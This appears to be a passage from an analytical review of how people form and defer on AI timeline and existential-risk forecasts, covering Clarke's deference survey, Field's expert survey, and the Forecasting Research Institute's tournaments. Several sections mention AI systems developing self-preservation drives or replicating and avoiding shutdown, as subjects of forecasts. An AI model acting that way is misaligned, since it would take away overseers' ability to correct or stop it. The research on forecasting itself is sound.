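Clarke and his collaborator McCaffary also calculated a weighted score, with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. The order changed a little, but the same names stayed at the top. The weights are a guess about how people defer, and imply that everyone who named three sources gave half their trust to the first, a third to the second and a sixth to the third. A respondent who almost entirely trusts her own judgement but glances at Cotra's number adds the same points to each as someone who is torn between the two.

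Respondents made little use of Metaculus or of AI Impacts' surveys of machine-learning researchers. This surprised Clarke, but he approved, since many researchers had given AI Impacts inconsistent answers and forecasting AGI is not their job. A commenter pointed out that Epoch AI's review of timelines gave more weight than the respondents did to Metaculus and Samotsvety (a group of experienced forecasters), and less to Cotra.

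The survey covers a single month, just before ChatGPT came out, and nobody seems to have repeated it. Kokotajlo would probably rank higher now that so many people have read AI 2027. Cotra's report would probably drop, since even Astral Codex Ten, which praises most of it, no longer finds its date plausible.

Later writers have also blurred what the respondents said. Cotra herself was the second most common source respondents said they deferred to, and Clarke listed her report as a separate answer, but *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* says the report came second. The difference mattered in October 2022 because Cotra's own median was by then about a decade earlier than her report's.

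### Fewer sources than names

Clarke thought that some of the people named had highly correlated views because they relied on similar assumptions or arguments. He therefore sorted the five outsiders whom respondents named most often into three groups. He put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky, along with the biological anchors report, in what he called the Open Philanthropy cluster, grouped Yudkowsky with his institute, and left Kokotajlo on his own.

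If the correlation between the errors of Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky was 0.5, a respondent who listed all three got only as much information as 1.5 independent experts would provide, though she may have felt that she had consulted three. Nobody has measured that correlation, and people in the same cluster could still give quite different dates, as when Karnofsky published a median 20 years later than Cotra's. The boundaries between clusters are also debatable. Kokotajlo had worked with Cotra's spreadsheet, so a reader who chose him over her was still relying partly on her framework.

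The answers may also overstate the variety of independent forecasts, because Clarke suspected that several of the less popular sources themselves deferred to people in the main clusters. Suppose twelve respondents each name a different person, and eight of those twelve people got their dates from Cotra. The results would show twelve sources, but only five people, Cotra and the other four, would have produced a forecast. Clarke couldn't check his data for this because the answers were anonymous.

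Cotra later wrote on LessWrong that she now defers heavily on timelines to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. She thought they understood the important arguments about as deeply as anyone and had far more practical experience with the newest AI systems. That is a sensible reason to defer, but it meant that anyone still deferring to Cotra had started deferring indirectly to the engineers, perhaps without knowing it.

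### How many people really relied on themselves

Clarke had not expected so many people to name themselves. He suggested that people with their own views might have been keener to respond "because it's cool to say you have inside views". A commenter added that anonymity would not fully solve this problem, since people may not want to admit even to themselves that they have no view of their own. The commenter proposed reading the results as answering "Who do people claim to defer to?"

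One respondent described their own experience of this in a LessWrong comment. They could not remember whether they had answered "inside view", but thought it likely. Looking back, they said their view at the time had really consisted of confusion, objections to other people's methods, and strong intuitions picked up from the people around them. Even when they thought the view was their own, Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had shaped it. The respondent said they would have given those forecasts less weight if they had come across them for the first time.

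Clarke acknowledged that the line between deferring and judging for oneself is vague. After reading Cotra's report for an hour and changing one assumption, one person might call the resulting forecast her own, while another might say he was deferring to Cotra. Clarke left respondents to draw the line themselves. A LessWrong writer who discusses careers with people worried about AI found that, under fairly rigorous questioning, nearly all of them said they were deferring or admitted that their date was a gut feeling. The number of people in Clarke's survey who named themselves is therefore better treated as an upper limit on how many had worked out their own forecast.

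The results are hard to generalise because the respondents had chosen to answer a question about deference, advertised in a post that urged people to be open about deferring. Clarke warned that they were probably not representative of forum users, let alone of everyone who makes decisions based on AI timelines.

### Naming one's sources

The post that advertised the survey, Clarke's (2022) *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, also proposed that people who report timelines say whom they defer to. Clarke suspected that people were treating each other's dates as independent when nearly all knowledge of the subject came from the same ten or so people. He feared that this would make the community overconfident, and that small groups would converge on similar dates simply because their members talked to each other. Leaving deference unstated also lets people avoid checking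 whether their way of deferring makes sense.

He therefore asked people without a view of their own to say whose view they were using, and asked anyone who requests a forecast to ask how the person arrived at it. In one of his model answers, the speaker simply defers to Cotra, who seems to have given the question the most thought. In another, the speaker admits having no view and not knowing whom to trust. These requests go further than asking people to publish their independent impressions, because they also cover the many people who don't have one.

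In one reply, Evan Gaensbauer described the problem that Clarke was trying to solve. In 2018, he had heard more than a dozen people say that AI was about to reach a certain level of ability. When he asked why, they said that many smart people they trusted were saying so. He asked a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from others and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. AI reached that level about a year later, so everyone who deferred to Hassabis had an accurate forecast, but a listener who counted a dozen separate opinions would have been far too confident in it. Gaensbauer added that when he asks people online whom they are deferring to, he often gets no answer.

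Another commenter, Emrik, doubted that people can always tell when they are deferring. Someone who hears that AGI is ten years away for certain technical reasons may believe that the reasons persuaded her, when she mostly trusted the speaker. The reasons she heard are also selective, since the speaker may have left out counterarguments and she may have sought out that speaker. Emrik compared this with asking philosophers of religion whether God exists. About 70% of them lean towards theism, compared with 16% of all philosophers surveyed, probably in part because believers are more likely to enter the field. Similarly, people who choose to work on AGI may be those who already expected it soon. Naming a source lets a listener ask how that source became an expert, though it doesn't remove either bias.

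The psychologist Geoffrey Miller described an opposite habit, "anti-deference". If people in AI safety distrust Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, they may become more confident that AGI is near when he says it isn't. They may also ignore whole fields, such as cognitive science or the history of technology. People who follow Clarke's advice would name the experts they trust, but usually not those they had dismissed.

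Clarke's proposal did prompt people to examine a source. In a LessWrong thread under *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, one commenter was surprised that people took the biological anchors model so seriously. He argued that applying it to primate vision would give an estimate many times higher than the computation AI had needed to match that ability. He now deferred to a simpler model of his own. Another commenter agreed that Cotra's estimates of computation were far too high but still considered her model the best one publicly available by many measures. Neither reported a new date, but they could argue about whether the model deserved its popularity because people had named it as a source instead of only saying "median 2040".

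### What counts as deferring

People in the same discussion also used "deference" to mean different things. One commenter, Aaron Mai, had understood it to mean adopting another person's probability outright. On the forums, it often seemed to mean moving towards that probability, or treating a confident opinion as evidence for the claim. The last two can change a forecast in opposite directions. If someone who is 90% sure of early AGI hears a respected forecaster say 70%, she will become less sure if she moves towards 70%, but more sure if she treats the forecaster's opinion as further evidence for early AGI.

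Mai suggested a survey that would ask people for their probabilities, show them someone else's, and then ask again. He proposed comparing their answers with a rule from a theoretical paper. Under this rule, a person with no earlier evidence should multiply her own odds by the other person's. If she starts at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) and hears 60% (3 to 2), she should move to 3 to 8, or 27%.

The rule would be a poor standard for AI timelines. If the same person hears 40%, her odds fall to 1 to 6, or 14%, even though the other forecaster gave a higher probability than she did. The rule treats 50% as the probability of someone who has no evidence, so it counts any lower number as evidence against the claim. That makes sense only if the other forecaster started at 50% and relied on entirely separate evidence. Forum members mostly start from different probabilities and have read the same posts. Mai's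 survey, unlike Clarke's, could still have shown how much people change their forecasts and whom they defer to.

### Whether to defer at all

The case for deferring starts with people's limited time. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, lists several arguments for it. Most people can find someone who knows more than they do, has better information and has thought about the question for thousands more hours. Combined forecasts have often beaten clever individuals who thought they could do better. People who know least about a subject are also the least able to notice mistakes in their own reasoning.

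Thinking for oneself, the usual alternative to deferring, is less independent than it sounds. According to the essay, nobody actually ignores all existing forecasts, learns machine learning from scratch and builds a new model of computing growth. Anyone who did might reach logically consistent but absurd conclusions.

The same author nevertheless decided against blind deference. Someone who adopts a forecaster's date without learning the reasoning behind it can't tell how a new AI system should change that date, and has to wait for the forecaster to revise it. If many people do this, surveys and prediction markets stop collecting independent opinions. The author recommends "mindful" deference, which involves learning why experts believe what they do before relying on them. The author adds that endless thinking about whom to trust can feel humble and rigorous but be a way to avoid learning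 about AI.

The essay attracted no comments on the EA Forum, but LessWrong users argued over a similar question in a thread about superforecasters. One user listed four good reasons to defer to people: they have a strong record on the exact subject, they belong to a profession that selects for being right about things that can be checked, as mathematics does, they repeatedly make arguments that hold up, or they are honest and much more intelligent than the person deferring. He thought superforecasters failed all four tests on AI, particularly the first, because they had consistently underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. Todd's comparison of forecasts by group supports him on that point.

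A former Metaculus employee agreed. When he asked professional forecasters about AI risk, he often found that they did not know the main arguments and had little interest in them. He thought they would have had to understand the arguments before they could really disagree with them.

Another user defended some deference to superforecasters. He argued that nobody has a proven record on everything that matters for AI, including technical progress, regulation and how quickly businesses adopt it. He would start from the superforecasters' numbers and move towards people who had done better, though he wanted someone to work out how far. He also thought the critic was using his own opinions about AI to dismiss people who disagreed with them. The critic agreed that he was, but didn't think this was circular, because one has to judge an expert's arguments somehow. The defender of deference suggested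 arguing from one's own view but acting partly on other people's.

Track records are hard to use here because very few long-range forecasts have come due. In one count of resolved Metaculus questions, 1,710 had a scorable final forecast, but only eight had a forecast from five years earlier. A track record on other subjects, good or bad, doesn't settle the matter either. In 2022, Ben Garfinkel argued in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* that people should be wary of deferring too much to Yudkowsky. After a long discussion, he wrote that he should have either dropped his overall claim about how much people should defer or defended it more explicitly, though he stood by other parts of the post.

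For some decisions, it may not matter much whose AI forecast people use. In the EA Forum discussion of *Enough about AI timelines*, one participant argued that anyone whose plans change with every new forecast probably needs a sturdier plan. But some projects do depend on the date. A LessWrong user interested in enhancing human intelligence, which would take decades, had talked to more than five funders, who all dismissed the idea because they expected AI sooner. If the funders had all deferred to the same few forecasters, an error by those forecasters would have misled all of them.

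### Familiarity with the arguments

The former Metaculus employee's complaint suggests that experts disagree because some haven't heard the arguments. Field (2025) looked for evidence of this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of AI researchers and engineers. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Fewer than a tenth, or at most about ten people, were safety researchers, and most of those came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the study.

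Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI and their familiarity with several technical terms. Field found that certain opinions tended to go together and described two outlooks. One is that AI is a controllable tool. People who lean this way tend to think that AI will have no goals of its own, that humans can always turn it off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. The other is that AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

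| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

*Average agreement in Field's survey, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).*

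Some respondents hold views from both outlooks. Field measured correlations between statements and showed a link between two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is a weak correlation. Of all respondents, 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

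Many respondents did not know ideas that LessWrong readers meet early on. One is instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. According to Field's abstract, 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or better. About 16% more knew a little about it, and the remaining 63% had at most heard the name.

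Respondents who knew AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned about AI risk. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. This gap is uncertain because only about 25 respondents knew the term well, so 15% of them is about four people. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief (0.23 squared).

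Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so their concern may have come first. The mix of professions could also produce much of the pattern. Suppose a survey includes 10 safety researchers, who all know a term and all deny that AI can always be turned off. Of the other 90 experts, 15 know the term and 75 don't. In each of these two groups, 40% think AI can always be turned off. Yet in the whole sample, only 24% of those who know the term (6 of 25) think so, compared with 40% of those who don't (30 of 75).

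Respondents could also hold an idea without knowing the term for it. About half expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, although most did not know the term "instrumental convergence". Others rejected the arguments for their own reasons. One read a passage that extrapolated from past progress and objected that a trend can always level off, which is a serious objection however much the respondent had read about AI safety.

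Field also tested whether reading changes people's minds. Each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random, and then rated the nine statements again. Three of the texts warned about technology, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay that predicts that AGI will arrive soon. The fourth, a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI, mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk and served as a comparison. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the change was not statistically significant.

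Field thinks this supports the idea that experts hold stable worldviews. The support is weak because only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 per text, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect. The readings also took less than five minutes, while a regular LessWrong reader may spend years with these arguments and the people who make them.

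## Controlled debates between people who disagree about AI

Field's participants read for less than five minutes. In two studies, the Forecasting Research Institute gave people who disagree about AI risk much more time, paid or rewarded them for arguing, and recorded their forecasts before and after. Much of the argument took place in writing on private online platforms, so these studies are the closest thing to a forum debate whose effect on forecasts was measured.

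### The persuasion tournament

The institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Over four stages, they forecast near and distant events and discussed their reasons in teams. They could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for persuasive arguments.

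*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a paper by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues on a follow-up study, reports that by the end of the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a broader category of AI catastrophe, the medians were 12% for experts and 2.13% for superforecasters. Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for every possible cause of extinction, but the gap was much wider for AI than for nuclear weapons or engineered diseases.

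Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. They think that participants, unlike the ideal Bayesians in Aumann's theorem, looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely on long-run questions because they could not soon be proved wrong. They point out that the people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These people also overestimated other participants' long-run forecasts of AI risk.

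These patterns are consistent with the explanation but don't establish it. Someone who thinks AI will be fairly safe until it far surpasses people in the 2040s, and very dangerous afterwards, would give ordinary forecasts for 2025 and extreme ones for 2100 without any bias. Misjudging other people's forecasts is harder to explain this way, but it could come from spending time mainly with people who agree. One participant, Peter McCluskey, wrote on LessWrong that after spending so much time there, he had mostly forgotten that some smart people considered recent AI advances mostly hype, and had been "unprepared to explain" why he disagreed with them. Karger and colleagues use both patterns to explain why neither side moved, but the patterns concern only the people most worried about AI.

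### The near-term forecasts, three years later

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the participants on 38 questions whose answers were known by the middle of that year. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups had also underestimated progress in AI. The experts had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2035. It happened in July 2025, and Christiano had also thought it very unlikely by then.

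The overall tie covers other subjects, such as climate technology, so it doesn't show that the two groups were equally good at forecasting AI. The experts were five years closer on the Olympiad, and Todd's later comparison also favoured AI experts over superforecasters. Still, near-term accuracy gave little help in deciding whom to believe about 2100. If two people have equally good records, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and an observer should trust each of them as much as before.

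### A smaller debate with more time

Bloggers offered reasons why the tournament had changed so few minds. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and had too little time to absorb them. McCluskey had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant, Damien Laird, wrote that his team's discussions had dwindled. The institute used the results of its next study to assess all three criticisms, though only Laird's post had appeared before that study began.

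The new study ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 with 22 people. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended or approved the concerned experts.

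Most of the discussion took place on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Skeptics had extra preparation, including a series of essays by Karnofsky and question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

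The study defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people are alive or the world economy is smaller than $1 trillion a year.

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
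| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. The skeptics contributed almost nothing to this, and it is unclear which way they moved, since their median rose while their mean fell. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited the growing response from governments and the public. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were starting to talk about regulation. One person went from 60% to 30%, partly because many leading figures in AI had signed a public statement about the danger.

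Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species had died out after humans appeared, one now thought it more likely that AI would take over without causing an existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason. The skeptics' arguments therefore explain little of the change. The project may still have helped indirectly, since one of the three who cited policy said they had thought more deeply about regulation. Christiano had similarly looked up past Olympiad problems because he wanted a bet.

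The study had no comparison group. If the organisers had also asked similar people for forecasts in April and late May, without any debate in between, they could have estimated how much the news alone had changed people's forecasts. People chosen for extreme views also tend to give slightly less extreme answers when asked again, which could explain some of the narrowing.

Researchers in other fields who work with their opponents don't often convert each other either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and about 41% gave complicated answers. Some said their joint studies had shown when each side's theory holds, but the AI debaters had no comparable experiment to test their views on human extinction.

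### Did the two sides understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. One was that the two sides had not engaged with each other enough or had misunderstood each other's arguments. At the end of the project, the researchers asked every participant for the three best arguments on each side and compared the answers.

The lists mostly matched. Concerned participants knew that skeptics thought extinction would require many unlikely steps, killing every human would be very hard, and the case for danger was mostly theoretical. Skeptics could explain why the other side worried about rapid progress, companies' incentives to hurry, and the difficulty of alignment.

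When the Forecasting Research Institute summarised the study on the EA Forum, a reader noticed that the skeptics' summary had left out an important argument from the concerned participants, that many things must go right for humanity to survive and some of them are unlikely. Skeptics also mentioned, much more often than the concerned participants did, that society should prepare for extremely dangerous scenarios even if they are improbable. A person can accept that argument while putting the risk at 0.1%, so it does not explain why someone else puts it at 25%.

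Seven skeptics and six concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, while one skeptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied. Some participants still felt misunderstood. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding as the main cause of the disagreement, which seems fair. They acknowledge that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than being able to summarise an argument, and that it may take more than eight weeks to develop.

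### How to score a crux

The two sides might instead have expected different things to happen in the next few years. In that case, much of their disagreement would disappear by 2030 as they saw who was right. To test this, the participants and organisers listed about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was to happen by 2030 and how high the risk by 2100 would be if it did. The researchers then calculated the risk that each person's answers implied if the event did not happen.

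In the table, Alice and Bob are an invented pair whom Rosenberg and colleagues use to illustrate a nearly perfect crux, and their event is an AI-driven explosion in economic growth. Blake and Yael are pseudonyms for a real skeptic and a real concerned participant. The event for them is METR, or a similar organisation, concluding that AI models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

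| | Alice | Bob | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the event happens by 2030 | 1% | 44% | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk by 2100, as they see it now | 1% | 40% | 0.2% | 22.9% |
| Risk if the event happens | 90% | 90% | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Alice and Bob are 39 points apart now, but they will be less than one point apart in 2030, whatever happens. Their disagreement about 2100 comes from what they expect in the next few years. Blake and Yael will be about 30.3 points apart if METR finds these abilities and 19.2 points apart if it doesn't.

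To get an expected gap, the researchers need one probability for the event. They convert Blake's and Yael's probabilities to odds, multiply them and take the square root, which gives √(0.176 × 0.460) = 0.285, or a probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is then:

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

The current gap is 22.7 points, and the best crux in the study would narrow it by one point, or about 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 points because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, on which a change from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than a change from 15% to 18%.

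The reduction is so small because nobody with consistent beliefs can expect to change their mind in a particular direction. By Yael's own estimates, her average forecast after 2030 will be 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 = 22.9%, the same as today. The same is true of Blake. If they agreed on how likely METR's finding was, the expected gap in percentage points would not change. It shrinks only because the combined probability, 22.2%, is lower than Yael's 31.5%, which gives less weight to the outcome that would raise her forecast. A crux can close a wide gap only if the two people disagree strongly about whether the event will happen and at least one of them would change their forecast a lot if it did. Alice and Bob meet both conditions, but no pair of groups in the study came close to meeting both.

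The skeptics' low starting point also limits the chance they can give to a large increase in their estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there's more than a 10% chance they will ever raise it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the full 0.1%.

Whether METR would find the dangerous abilities by 2030 was the best available crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The median skeptic would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1%, if METR found the abilities, but gave this only a 1% chance. Most of the expected convergence comes from the case in which METR doesn't find them and the median concerned participant lowers their estimate from 25% to about 23%. If METR did find them, some concerned participants would become more worried because dangerous AI had come sooner than expected, while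 others would be reassured that testers had caught it.

The answers to several commonly discussed questions would not have changed the median participant's view in either group. These included whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require companies to test AI systems before deployment. The wording of the questions may explain some of these results, because participants spent at most ten minutes on most questions. For example, both sides thought instrumental convergence mattered, yet a question about published demonstrations of it scored zero, partly because some participants thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce.

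Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the near-term events they examined explain little of the disagreement about 2100. They did not ask how people would react if several surprising events happened together. Ten events that each explain a little of the disagreement could together explain much more of it than one does, but not if they would all happen or all fail to happen together.

### Waiting for their own side to move

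For each group, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For concerned participants, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say their probability of catastrophe had halved. The five included Christiano and Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute.

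The median concerned participant gave the alignment researchers a 20% chance of becoming much less worried, and would cut their forecast from 25% to 6% if that happened. The median skeptic would raise theirs from 0.1% to 1% if the superforecasters became more worried. Both groups gave much less weight to the other's authorities, though concerned participants gave superforecasters some. Of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven would not change their forecasts at all. One of them, under the pseudonym Gus, explained that these researchers thought very differently from him, so if they didn't convince him now, he wasn't sure he should follow them later.

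The alignment researchers' opinions are therefore a crux, but learning them would probably widen the gap. "Riley", a concerned participant at 30%, would fall to 15% if the researchers became less worried and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. "Claire", a skeptic at 0.0000001%, would not move either way. Both thought the researchers would probably keep their views, so the two participants would probably be about 33 points apart in 2030 instead of 30.

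Rosenberg and colleagues think these answers are more likely to reflect an inference about evidence than conformity. If people whose judgement you trust change their minds, they have probably seen important new evidence. Their opinion also sums up their reaction to everything that has happened, including events nobody thought to ask about, so it should be more informative than almost any single event. But the same reasoning applies to the other side's experts, and the skeptics gave them no weight. The answers therefore show whom each group trusts as well as how useful a summary opinion can be.

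Trusting one's own side is a kind of deference, so it carries the usual risk of double counting. A group may also react too slowly if its members all wait for each other. However, the participants only predicted that they would follow their peers, and nobody has yet checked whether they do.

### Agreeing on the danger but not the century

The two sides disagreed less when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes. These included extinction, AI halving the human population, and a collapse in average well-being.

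| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Skeptics' median | Concerned participants' median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

*Medians for separate periods need not add up to 100%.*

The skeptics gave about a 30% chance of a terrible outcome from AI within a thousand years, and the concerned participants about 40%. Even before 2100, the concerned group's median for such an outcome was less than five times the skeptics', compared with more than 160 times for an existential catastrophe. The groups agreed more partly because this question is much broader, and no one alive today will be able to check the forecasts for 3023. But the table shows that the skeptics did not consider AI harmless, and one of them called a 1% risk high.

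The two groups also disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive in remote places. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median skeptic gave 1%.

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median probability was 90% among skeptics and 88% among concerned participants. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median year was 2045 for concerned participants and 2450 for skeptics, and three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". Skeptics expected some important tasks to keep needing people and thought robots would take much longer than software. They also gave a 20% chance that society would develop powerful AI without deploying it widely, compared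 with 4% among concerned participants.

This is why a dispute over near dates should be kept apart from a dispute over risk by 2100. The participants also estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The median was 43% among the concerned participants and 2% among the skeptics, and every skeptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. But both groups were split internally over what such growth would mean for the risk of catastrophe. Ten of the 22 participants said that it would raise the risk, eight that it would lower it, and four that it would make no difference. Explosive growth could be a sign that AI had become dangerously powerful or that people had learned to control powerful AI, so two forecasters who agreed on the date could still draw opposite conclusions about the danger.

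Experts and superforecasters can also agree about nearer harms. In the ninth wave of its expert panel in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Their median years for AGI in the previous wave were also close, at 2050 and 2047. The panel had different participants and questions from the tournament, so this agreement doesn't mean that the tournament's two camps have since converged.

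The stalemates in the tournament and the 2023 study are therefore little evidence about whether debate can change AI timelines. People who forecast near-term AI progress get regular feedback, such as the Olympiad result or a new measurement from METR, and the AI 2027 team has changed its dates several times in response. An early Olympiad gold can prove a skeptic wrong about the pace of progress without much changing their view of extinction risk, especially if they already expected very capable AI by 2100.

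### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues' last explanation is that the two sides have different worldviews that extend beyond AI. The skeptics tended to assume the world usually changes slowly, which would make rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with many large mammals. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

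Readers of the institute's summary on the EA Forum doubted that this last difference was one of worldview. One commented that nobody knew whether the concerned participants trusted such arguments on other subjects. If they trusted them only about AI, they might be making an exception for an idea they were attached to. Another said that people who predict a break with history have to explain why it will happen, while skeptics can simply say that nothing like it has happened before. On this view, the concerned participants relied on theory because their position required it, whether or not they usually did so.

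A third reader accepted this but did not think it helped the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. The reader thought that an argument that can't persuade a group of smart people with good forecasting records is probably not strong enough. The strength of this objection depends on how well superforecasters judge such arguments, and their records come mostly from questions about the next two years.

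The study can't settle the matter, because its participants debated only AI. The Forecasting Research Institute wants to see whether the same split appears in other disputes and whether personality plays a part. Skeptics spent more time on each question and met deadlines more often, so they may be more conscientious. But the organisers chose most of them because they had done well in forecasting tournaments, where patience with such tasks helps. The difference may therefore come from that selection and have nothing to do with why the skeptics doubt that AI will kill everyone.

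### An hour with a more mixed audience

People with less settled views seem easier to persuade. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, drawing on objections he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

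About 180 people attended, and 89 completed an anonymous survey before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming companies continued largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 kept the same answer.

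| How much they had heard about the subject | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

*One further person had heard nothing at all.*

The pattern is clear, but it rests on few people. The experts' decline comes from two people, and the 12-point rise among people who had heard only a little comes from nine, who moved up by about one range on average. That group's confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience.

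Before the talk, people's estimates did not differ significantly by how much they had heard about the subject. Afterwards, those who knew less tended to give higher estimates than those who knew more. Kestin and Soares suggest that the more knowledgeable people may have been better able to use counterarguments, such as that AI systems trained on human writing might understand human values well.

Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, which had no comparison audience that heard a skeptic or no talk at all. The survey asked about prior familiarity only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds might have underestimated how much they knew before. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its starting median of about 50% was about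 ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. There was no later survey to check whether the increase lasted, and it might have faded within a week. Even a lasting increase wouldn't show that the estimates had become more accurate.

### Would the same happen on a forum?

The institute made it easier for people to change their minds than it is on LessWrong or the EA Forum. It paid participants by the hour in the 2023 study, gave them deadlines, and had moderators step in when discussions became combative. Participants had to describe their opponents' views to their opponents' satisfaction, and were corrected on a video call if they failed. They also had no audience to impress or karma to lose. If arguments barely changed people's minds under these conditions, a public thread between two committed opponents is unlikely to do better. The exchanges between Yudkowsky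 and his critics fit this expectation, since they ended without either side announcing a new forecast.

But the organisers also chose people who would be unusually hard to persuade, recruiting only from the two ends of the debate. A forum thread may have hundreds of undecided readers for each person who comments, and those readers are probably more like the newcomers at Harvard than like the 22 debaters. An exchange could therefore change many readers' forecasts without changing either author's. The institute's debates were private, so there were no such readers to survey.

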